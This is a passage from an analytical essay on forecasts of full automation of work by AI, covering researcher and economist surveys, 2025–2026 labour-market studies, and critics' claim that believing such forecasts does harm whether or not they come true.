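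Past predictions are better evidence about forecasters. Simon and Hinton were brilliant and had seen impressive machines, yet both were far too confident about dates, so an expert's confidence alone deserves little weight. It is also hard to identify better forecasters by their records because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few settled forecasts to check whether things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

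### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers has produced two very different forecasts, and people on both sides quote the one that supports their view. In three surveys, Grace and colleagues asked two nearly identical questions, one about every task and the other about every occupation. For each question, the table gives the year by which respondents together saw a 50% chance of full automation.

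| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it, yet the 2023 survey's forecast date for every occupation was 69 years later than its date for every task. Chance differences between the groups asked each question probably don't explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the questions at random and the gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

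The two questions were presented differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know whether either difference explains the gap.

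Another change of wording had a large effect. Respondents who were asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave answers that came to 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Most respondents seem to have had no settled belief, and to have worked out an answer from whatever the question brought to mind.

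The method of averaging may also exaggerate the swings. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. If 49 of 100 respondents were sure that full automation would be possible by 2060, and 51 were sure it would not be possible until 2160, the average would stay at 49% for a century and pass 50% only in 2160. If two of the 51 changed their minds, it would pass 50% in 2060. Real answers are more spread out, but a similar split could help explain why the date for all occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023.

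So neither 2047 nor 2116 should be quoted as what AI researchers believe. The direction of change is more informative. Similar groups answered the same questions in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 group gave earlier dates for both milestones. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

The expected date has also stayed near the middle of the century as the years have passed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. They asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than in later surveys, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

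Respondents gave these answers in October 2023, before AI could do most of what the current forecasts rely on, although Grace and colleagues didn't publish them in a journal until October 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, this was still the latest large survey of its kind in early 2026.

The expert panel's forecast is newer, but it is about AGI and leaves out physical work. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute states this condition, but people who quote 2050 often omit it. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with even odds only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same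 people.

The panel had raised its estimate of AI's likely impact by 2040 over the previous nine months. Members rate that impact on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their dates for AGI may have moved since.

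The expert panel's forecasts are still very far from those of the AI Futures Project, which gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. Forecasts that move this much within two years can't be very precise. The panel's mistakes about software give some reason to think it also expects AGI too late. They give less reason to think so about full automation, which also depends on robots and employers.

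### What economists and forecasters expect

AI researchers have no special knowledge of labour markets, so Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put detailed questions about the American economy to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

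They described three ways AI might develop by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate case, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid case, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

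Economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance on average, the moderate case 47% and the slow case 39%. Superforecasters gave the rapid case 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Respondents then forecast the economy twice, once based on what they actually expected and once assuming the rapid case comes true. The table shows the median answers for 2050, with policy researchers and people from AI companies grouped as AI experts.

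| | Recent level | Economists, actual expectation | Economists, rapid case | AI experts, rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

(The paper's abstract gives growth of around 4% in the rapid case, but that figure is for experts in general.)

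Unemployment hardly rises even in the rapid case, because the statistic counts only people who are looking for work and so leaves out those who give up. The participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, is therefore the better measure of whether people still have a role in the economy.

Participation would fall partly because the population is ageing. To isolate the effect of AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid case with the slow one, in which economists expect 59.2% participation in 2050. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

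These changes are large but far short of full automation. Economists expect that twenty years after machines surpass people at most tasks, more than half of adults will still be working or looking for work. Many of them pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. No group's median forecast came close to the 30% yearly growth that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

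#### How far they disagree

The median forecasts leave out a great deal of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives economists' 80% range for participation in the rapid case in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, about 14% of it lay below 45%. The rate dipped to 60.1% in April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Experts were similarly uncertain about growth. In a later round of the expert panel, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

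The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about the future of the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
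| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Converted into percentage points, the second column shows that economists typically differ by about 4.2 points over how a given level of AI would affect participation, and by only about 0.3 points because they disagree about the speed of AI. An economist at the upper quartile gives the rapid case a 20% chance, and one at the lower quartile gives it 6.7%. If the rapid case lowers participation by about four points, that difference in probability changes their overall forecasts by only about half a point, which is why the second number is small.

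This supports the view that economists and AI optimists disagree about economics, such as how much bottlenecks matter, and would still disagree if AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030. But the method may overstate this, because people may picture different AI when they imagine the rapid case. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little. The three cases also describe AI only in 2030, which complicates the 2050 figures. Two economists who agree about 2030 could disagree about how far AI will advance by 2050, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics. This second objection applies much less to the 2030 figures, which support the same conclusion.

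The sample may also not represent economists in general. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and they included just two of the famous economists the researchers had hoped for. Respondents were younger and more European than the invitees, so the researchers reweighted the results to correct for this. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past trends. Byrnes would probably add that many economists had never seriously imagined machines that can do most work. The forecasts are good evidence that full automation by 2050 is a minority view among economists who have spent a day thinking about AI, but only weak evidence that the majority is right.

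Some professional forecasters expect a much faster fall. In *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Ľuboš Saloky predicts that overall employment will be about 11% lower by 2035. Economists expect a proportionally similar fall in participation by 2050 in the rapid case. Another forecaster there, Patrick Molgaard, replies that obsolete jobs can disappear slowly. Employment of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, although digital cameras had already made their main task pointless.

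### Jobs data to late 2026

The best-known evidence from jobs data that AI has begun to replace workers is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations were unaffected. The falls were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that can be done remotely.

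We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but a hiring slump unrelated to age could also produce it. EIG (2026), a paper from the Economic Innovation Group think tank, describes a hypothetical occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Its employers stop all hiring for a year but lay nobody off. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and nobody has replaced the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has lost a quarter of its members, while every other age group is the same size.

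Hiring slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, so this illusion would be strongest there. The argument explains why the losses appear among the young, but it doesn't explain why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, and AI could still be the reason for that.

Two other findings make AI a less likely cause of the fall in young people's employment. First, the fall seems to have started before ChatGPT came out. Nemecek, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, describes an analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles in which the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. Second, a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues summarise, found similar falls in young people's employment but no strong link to whether their firms had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers,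 their employment should have fallen most at the firms that used it.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that remote work has made firms reluctant to hire inexperienced people and is the main cause of higher unemployment among recent graduates, according to the Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026). That conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result for jobs that can't be done remotely. AI and remote work could both be causes, since many of the desk jobs that AI can do can also be done from home.

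#### Slower hiring, not more layoffs

By late 2026, researchers at several regional Federal Reserve Banks had traced how people move in and out of work. Unemployment settles at about *s*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. With made-up rates of 1% for *s* and 25% for *f*, unemployment is 3.8%. It rises to 4.8% if *f* drops to 20%, or if *f* stays at 25% and *s* rises to 1.25%. The unemployment rate alone therefore doesn't show whether firms are dismissing more people or hiring fewer.

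Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November study from the Cleveland Fed, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving jobs any faster than before.

Workers highly exposed to AI account for only part of the slowdown in job finding. In the Richmond Fed study *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso attribute almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to people taking longer to leave unemployment. Job-finding rates fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the total decline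 in job finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

In January, the Dallas Fed had given a slightly different explanation. It found lower employment in exposed occupations only among the young, mainly because fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they have a job lined up before graduating. It attributed little of this to layoffs or to unemployed people struggling to find work. The studies measure different things, and finding work may have become harder for unemployed people later in the year, but none of the studies attributes the lower employment to mass layoffs.

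The first effects of AI might nonetheless appear as slower hiring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, note that firms may cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so people looking for their first professional job should suffer first. They examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, arguing that this might be the first summer when AI use was widespread enough to matter. Summer is also when new graduates look for work, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

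They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the graduates' rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They saw some sign of higher unemployment only in occupations that allow remote work.

That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate jobs, but they could have missed a smaller effect. If a survey included 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, the rate would have to rise by about 2.4 percentage points before the change was statistically significant. They also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had gradually been making it harder for graduates to find work since 2023, the baseline would already include some of that effect. Their result is therefore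 compatible with Kaymak's.

Other recent studies also describe a fairly calm labour market. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted far worse, so the company had no obvious motive to play down the effects. A Yale Budget Lab analysis on 14 October found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), published in November, reported that the long-term unemployment rate had been stable since August 2025. In most age and education groups, however, the share of unemployed people who had been out of work for at least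 six months was higher than before the pandemic, and graduates were losing some of their advantage.

Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to start careers in exposed occupations, though remote work and a general hiring slump could explain much of the same pattern. The studies don't support the idea that AI is already causing mass unemployment.

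### Why calm data do not refute a later date

Forecasts of full automation in the 2030s or 2040s are consistent with most people having jobs in 2026. Suppose the share of jobs that AI has automated doubles every year and reaches 50% in 2030. The share in 2026 would be about 3%. Economists would struggle to detect this, because the losses would be spread over several years in which millions of people changed jobs for other reasons.

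How much a year of calm jobs data should change confidence in a forecast depends on how likely the calm would be if the forecast were right and if it were wrong. For example, a reader might give a forecast a 30% chance of being right and think calm data in 2026 would be 95% likely if it were wrong. If the forecast puts the start of mass job losses after 2028, calm in 2026 might be 80% likely even if the forecast is right, and the reader's 30% should fall only to about 27%. If it puts the start in 2025, calm in 2026 might be only 10% likely if the forecast is right, and the 30% should fall to about 4%. The jobs data are therefore strong evidence against the fast end of Amodei's range and almost no evidence about Erdil's median of 2040.

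AI has kept improving across a wide range of office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their own fields. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88–97% of the time.

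They found steady progress across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in particular areas. This makes it more likely that some warning will appear in the data before large job losses. But Gans and Goldfarb's model implies that a firm may keep a job almost unchanged for years and then automate several of its tasks together, so a warning isn't guaranteed. Also, most employers wouldn't send a client a minimally acceptable report without checking it.

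Forecasters of full automation should be able to say what data would support their forecast. Rising unemployment would not be enough, because an ordinary recession would also cause it. The useful signs are those that a recession or a hiring slump would not produce.

| Sign that AI is replacing workers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Losses spread from beginners to experienced workers in exposed occupations | Brynjolfsson and colleagues found experienced workers' employment stable up to September 2025 |
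| The firms that use AI most cut the most jobs | The Danish study found no strong link |
| Pay falls in exposed work | A 2026 study by Davis, which Karger and colleagues cite, found that it had not |
| Output per worker grows unusually fast | About 1.9% a year on the latest figures in Karger and colleagues, which is ordinary |
| People who lose exposed jobs stop working instead of changing occupation | Participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, which ageing could explain |

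No single sign would be enough to show that AI was replacing office workers on a large scale. For example, output per worker could rise quickly because AI makes people more productive, and pay could fall in one occupation because too many people had trained for it. If all five signs appeared together and persisted through an economic recovery, they would be strong evidence.

Even that would fall well short of full automation. When machines took over farm work and weaving, people eventually moved into other jobs, and former office workers might move into nursing or construction. The forecast of full automation requires that displaced workers have no other jobs to move into. The strongest evidence for it would be new industries that grow large while employing hardly anyone, and demand for electricians and carers falling at the same time as demand for accountants.

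## The argument that believing the forecast does harm whether or not it is true

People can act on a forecast long before anyone knows whether it is right. An employer who expects full automation can dismiss staff, a minister can close a training scheme, and an investor can fund a data centre. Some critics think such decisions do harm even if the forecast comes true. Their argument has four premises:

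1. Some of the people who believe the forecast have power over others, as employers, officials and heads of AI companies do.
2. The belief makes workers and institutions look as if machines will soon replace them, and it makes delay look costly.
3. The resulting decisions are hard to undo. A hospital can dismiss a radiologist in a day, but a new one has to train for more than a decade.
4. Other people bear much of the cost.

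None of the premises is about whether the forecast is true, so the argument seems to hold whether it is true or false. The amount of harm may still depend on whether full automation happens. The critics also have to show that the believers would have acted differently without the belief.

### Who makes the argument

The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who left Stability AI in 2023 because he objected to training AI on copyrighted work without permission, asks why anyone would attempt to automate all work, whether or not they succeed. His question is about the aim, so it doesn't depend on when full automation might arrive. A company could do damage by trying and failing, and if it succeeded, people would lose their livelihoods. Mechanize's founders have an answer, since they expect full automation to make most people much better off. Newton-Rex challenges them to defend that goal but doesn't show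 that they are wrong.

In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". They mean that a technology that is supposed to solve every problem can take priority over any other use of money or attention. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Brennan and colleagues see similar reasoning in the debate about DOGE, the US cost-cutting body. They also say the race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the AI people already use.

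Critics also object that forecasters treat workers as casualties of change rather than experts on it. A nurse may know which of her tasks software could take over, but a manager who expects to replace her in two years has little reason to ask her.

Schmidt's reasoning could be right if AGI were close and likely to produce cheap clean energy, so the harm in that example depends on whether the forecast is true. Brennan and colleagues argue that the forecast is weak, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey dates from early 2025, before most of the progress that forecasters now rely on. The point about nurses is stronger, because a hospital would need nurses' knowledge to introduce even very capable machines.

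In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that talk of AI surpassing people at everything draws attention away from harm that AI already does. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. The forecast makes campaigns against such practices seem pointless: "Why reorganize the workplace when work itself might soon be obsolete?"

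This is plausible, but O'Sullivan doesn't show that governments would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had talked about superintelligence. He criticises an American executive order for focusing on powerful future models, yet acknowledges that it also covered labour and civil rights. He also calls the finances of AI a "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose" arrangement, in which investors keep the profits if AGI arrives and the public pays for the data centres if it doesn't. These are separate complaints, because unshared profits are a problem only if the forecast is right and useless data centres only if it is wrong.

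Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the warnings themselves do damage. In April 2026 he called Amodei's forecast of job losses "wrong, destructive, and dangerous" (Business Today, *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'*, 2026). He also said a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He worries that exaggerated claims lead people to make life-altering decisions, and he advises students to go to college.

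There is little evidence for this so far. Angelo (2026) acknowledges in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that no research shows how such warnings affect school students. A Gallup poll found that the share of people aged 14 to 29 who feel anxious or angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, but the rise may have other causes. LeCun also does not distinguish between two kinds of harm. A frightened teenager suffers whether or not the forecast is right, but giving up college is a mistake only if the degree would have been worth having.

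### How expectations change the present

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of how a belief about the future can change what happens. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it doesn't have enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. They then cite the outcome as proof that they were right. He noted that a prophecy can also defeat itself by leading people to prevent what it predicts.

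If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now have so few that they might have to rely on software, however many tumours it missed, and Hinton would have looked right. Forecasts of automation can also provoke resistance. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, one of their demands was to keep AI out of their work, but they won only protections for their credits and pay, as New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress* describes.

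Biggs (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and found that such effects are real but often modest. In experiments, researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than their classmates. But studies of American bank panics, including the one in Chicago in 1932, found little evidence that panics often destroyed sound banks. Most of the banks that failed had been weaker to begin with.

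Full automation as a whole is unlikely to be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense. Believing the forecast attracts money and researchers, which may bring automation sooner, but it won't by itself enable a robot to rewire a house. Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers secretly reversed the popularity rankings on a music website. Unpopular songs became popular and popular ones lost listeners, but over time the very best songs began to climb back.

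The argument about harm, though, requires only that beliefs have consequences, which Biggs calls a truism. The forecast doesn't have to fulfil itself. More usefully, Biggs explains how people come to act on beliefs without good evidence. They may have so much power over others that nobody can correct them. They may stand to lose a lot by waiting for evidence, and one kind of mistake may be far worse than the other. Or somebody may gain by spreading the belief. All of these can apply to an employer who hears from an AI company that competitors are about to automate.

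Beckert (2016), in *Imagined Futures*, argues that expectations drive modern economies and can throw them into crisis. Investors can't calculate the odds of something that has never happened, so they act on a story about the future as if it were true. Beckert calls such stories fictional expectations, and thinks economic power is partly the ability to get other people to act on your story. His *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism* (2016) gives the example of a July 2012 speech in which Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese debt fell immediately, although nothing else about those economies had changed.

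A story about the future isn't always enough to make it happen. A book published in 1999 predicted that the Dow Jones index of American shares, then at about 10,600, would reach 36,000 within six years. In 2005 the index was still below 11,000.

Beckert argues that without fictional expectations nobody would invest in a new product or spend years training for a career, so he doesn't regard them as a defect. It follows that a forecast's uncertainty alone doesn't make it wrong to act on. His theory also supports LeCun's worry better than the anecdote about depressed students does. People who stop believing in a career stop training for it, which can cause a shortage of workers even if the work is never automated.

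### The promise of automation in postwar America

Americans have acted on a similar forecast before. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, executives, union leaders, presidents and student radicals came to believe that machines would soon do most manual work. In *Labor's End*, Resnikoff (2022) argues that this promise hid how people's jobs were getting worse. A vice president at Ford coined the word "automation" in 1946, and few people agreed on what it meant. Resnikoff thinks Ford used it to make speeding up work and fighting unions look like the natural progress of technology.

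Resnikoff's clearest example is office work. In University of Illinois Press' *Q&amp;A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he explains that computer makers persuaded businesses to buy their machines by promising to reduce the need for labour. Businesses instead ended up with more clerical workers, because they replaced skilled secretaries with large numbers of poorly paid women who punched holes in data cards. This work was faster and more monotonous.

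In meatpacking, the union let companies bring in power tools in exchange for somewhat better retirement benefits and the right to transfer to other jobs. The faster pace led to layoffs, and many of the laid-off workers went into retraining. The union's president later complained that the retraining only taught them to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill".

The beliefs of union leaders mattered as well as those of employers. At a meeting of ten large unions in 1957, officials weren't sure whether automation was a revolution, but one warned against the labour movement becoming known as "weepers" who opposed progress. Union leaders might have bargained harder over the pace of work if they had been less afraid of seeming backward.

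Resnikoff understates the role of machines. Chris Tilly, who studies technology in retail jobs, calculates in *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (Catalyst, 2022) that inflation-adjusted output per American manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974. Some of this came from faster work and a changing mix of products, but Tilly attributes most of it to better technology. In *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, Resnikoff did accept, speaking to Checa, that machines replace some labour. He also said that language models were narrow tools, a view that the mathematical results of 2026 have made hard to defend.

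The history shows that powerful people can use a forecast of automation to make work worse. But the forecast in this case was false, so the history can't show that believing a true one also does harm. Believing in automation sometimes helped workers. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted that shipping containers would replace many of its members and gave up their jobs in exchange for generous retirement benefits. That forecast was largely right, and the members who acted on it did well. But the deal excluded a generation of junior dockworkers, who went on doing hard work without those benefits.

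### When it pays to act early

Suppose an organisation thinks that within a year AI will be able to do an office's work. It can dismiss the staff now or wait. If it dismisses them and AI can do the work by then, it ends up $10 million better off than if it had waited. If AI can't, it has to rebuild the team and ends up $30 million worse off. If the chance that AI can do the work in time is *p*, the expected gain from acting early, in millions of dollars, is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30. The organisation should therefore wait unless the chance is above 75%.

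Few forecasters are that confident. Even the AI Futures Project gives only a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A single office may be easier to automate than all white-collar work, but an organisation that used the project's figure should wait. So should an organisation whose estimate has risen from 20% to 60%. Believing the forecast much more strongly therefore needn't change the decision, unless the organisation makes a mistake such as treating 60% as certainty or forgetting the cost of rebuilding.

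Fear of competitors can lower the threshold for acting early. If the organisation would lose 90 by waiting when AI arrives, because faster rivals would take its customers, it should act early whenever the chance of AI arriving is above 25% (30 ÷ 120). AI companies face the same pressure. An opinion article on CuencaHighLife points out that if replacing people with AI is inevitable, every company should race to be the one that does it. The race is then partly self-fulfilling, because each company that joins gives the others more reason to hurry.

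These sums include only the effects on the organisation. We can return to the original figures and assume that early dismissal also causes the staff and their families a loss of 15, whether or not AI arrives.

| Chance that AI arrives | Organisation's expected gain | Overall gain, counting the cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −25 |
| 75% | 0 | −15 |
| 90% | 6 | −9 |
| 100% | 10 | −5 |

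An organisation that is certain of the forecast, and right, gains 10 by acting early but still does more harm than good. In this example, acting early therefore does net harm whether or not the forecast is true, but only because the cost to others exceeds the most that the organisation can gain. If the cost to others were 4, early dismissal would be worthwhile overall whenever the chance that the forecast is true was above 85%.

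The harm to the staff also probably depends on whether AI arrives. If it does, they lose their jobs a year early, but if it doesn't, they lose jobs they could have kept for decades. Suppose the harm to them is 5 if AI arrives and 20 if it doesn't. Early dismissal is then worthwhile overall if the probability that AI arrives is above about 91%, and if arrival is certain, the overall gain is 5. Even then, believing the forecast harms the staff, though it does no harm on balance.

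The same distinction applies to the other harms that critics describe.

| What believers may do or feel | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employers dismiss staff early | Staff lose their pay sooner | Staff lose jobs they could have kept, and employers pay to rebuild |
| Governments help to pay for data centres | The data centres are useful, though investors may keep the profits | Taxpayers bear the loss |
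| Students give up college | This may be sensible | They miss a useful qualification |
| Teenagers despair about the future | They suffer | They suffer |
| Governments neglect warehouse conditions | Workers suffer until machines replace them | Workers suffer for much longer |

Believing the forecast would therefore harm some people whether or not it is true. But most of these harms are worse if the forecast is false, so its credibility still matters. The claim that believing it does more harm than good in both cases goes much further, and nobody has added up the harms and benefits needed to settle it.

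### Belief as a pretext

An employer who blames AI for job cuts might have made the same cuts without the forecast, which would then have affected only the reason the employer gave publicly. Angelo mentions suspicions that some companies have blamed AI because it was convenient.

Biggs raises a similar problem with Merton's account of racial discrimination. Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that hatred and fear were the real motives and the belief was a rationalisation. He suggests asking whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if they had come to believe that black people were equally intelligent, because if they wouldn't have, the belief wasn't the cause.

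Some of the managers in Resnikoff's history would probably fail this test, because moving a factory can save money whatever a manager believes about robots. Resnikoff writes in *The Misanthropic Sublime*, the dissertation behind the book, that in the name of progress these managers broke unions and moved jobs to places with cheaper, non-union labour.

But a pretext works only if somebody believes it. Biggs gives the example of a politician who cynically provokes another country. The politician gains only if voters think their own country is the victim. Likewise, an employer who privately doubts that AI will replace anyone can use the forecast to impress investors or weaken a union, provided the investors or the union take it seriously. The forecast can then do harm even though the powerful person doesn't believe it, so the first premise is too narrow.

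Many people building AI seem to sincerely believe the forecast. Qureshi reports that the journalist Jasmine Sun asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. Their answers are good evidence that they believe the forecast, but weaker evidence that the belief drives their work, because Sun found that they had various motives for building AI.

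### Helpful belief and harmful disbelief

Believing the forecast can also lead people to do good. In the 1960s Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, and Willard Wirtz, the US labour secretary, saw automation as a reason to retrain workers and share the gains from higher productivity. Resnikoff's dissertation traces the influence of such ideas on the Great Society, President Johnson's expansion of welfare programmes. A false forecast may therefore have helped people who needed support for other reasons. The CuencaHighLife article that describes the race to replace people also urges governments to plan support for workers now.

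Disbelief can be harmful for the same reason. Suppose that preparing income support costs a government 5 and would prevent losses of 100 if mass unemployment came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. Someone who puts the chance of automation at 20% should prepare income support and keep the office staff. Someone who wrongly puts it at 1% would also keep the staff, but would leave people without help if their jobs disappeared.

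LeCun told Axios that the idea of AI eliminating 20% of jobs was "ridiculously stupid". If a government adopted that view and it turned out to be wrong, the mistake could do far more harm than unnecessary anxiety would. Amodei defends his warnings by saying that AI companies should stop "sugar-coating" what is coming. To judge such warnings fairly, one would have to weigh the distress they cause against the preparation they prompt. LeCun leaves out the preparation because he is sure the forecast is false.

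The harm that comes from believing the forecast isn't evidence against it, just as a patient's misery at a diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. O'Sullivan comes close to overlooking this by treating who benefits from belief in AGI as a more fundamental question than whether AGI is coming. Whether it is coming largely determines how much governments should spend on preparing for it. Critics would do better to ask believers for stronger evidence before they make irreversible decisions whose consequences others will bear. Believers could agree to that without giving up the forecast.

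### Evidence that belief is a cause

To show that belief causes these decisions, researchers need to compare people who are alike except in what they expect. The most direct method is to change the expectations of randomly chosen employers and see whether their plans change. Biggs warns that such experiments usually understate the effect, because participants often distrust what researchers tell them. Experiments also can't show how common the belief is outside the study.

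Other methods use ordinary records:

- Researchers could ask executives when they expect AI to take over their staff's work, and then follow the companies for several years. If belief is a cause, those who gave early dates should cut more jobs than companies with similar sales, debts and use of AI.
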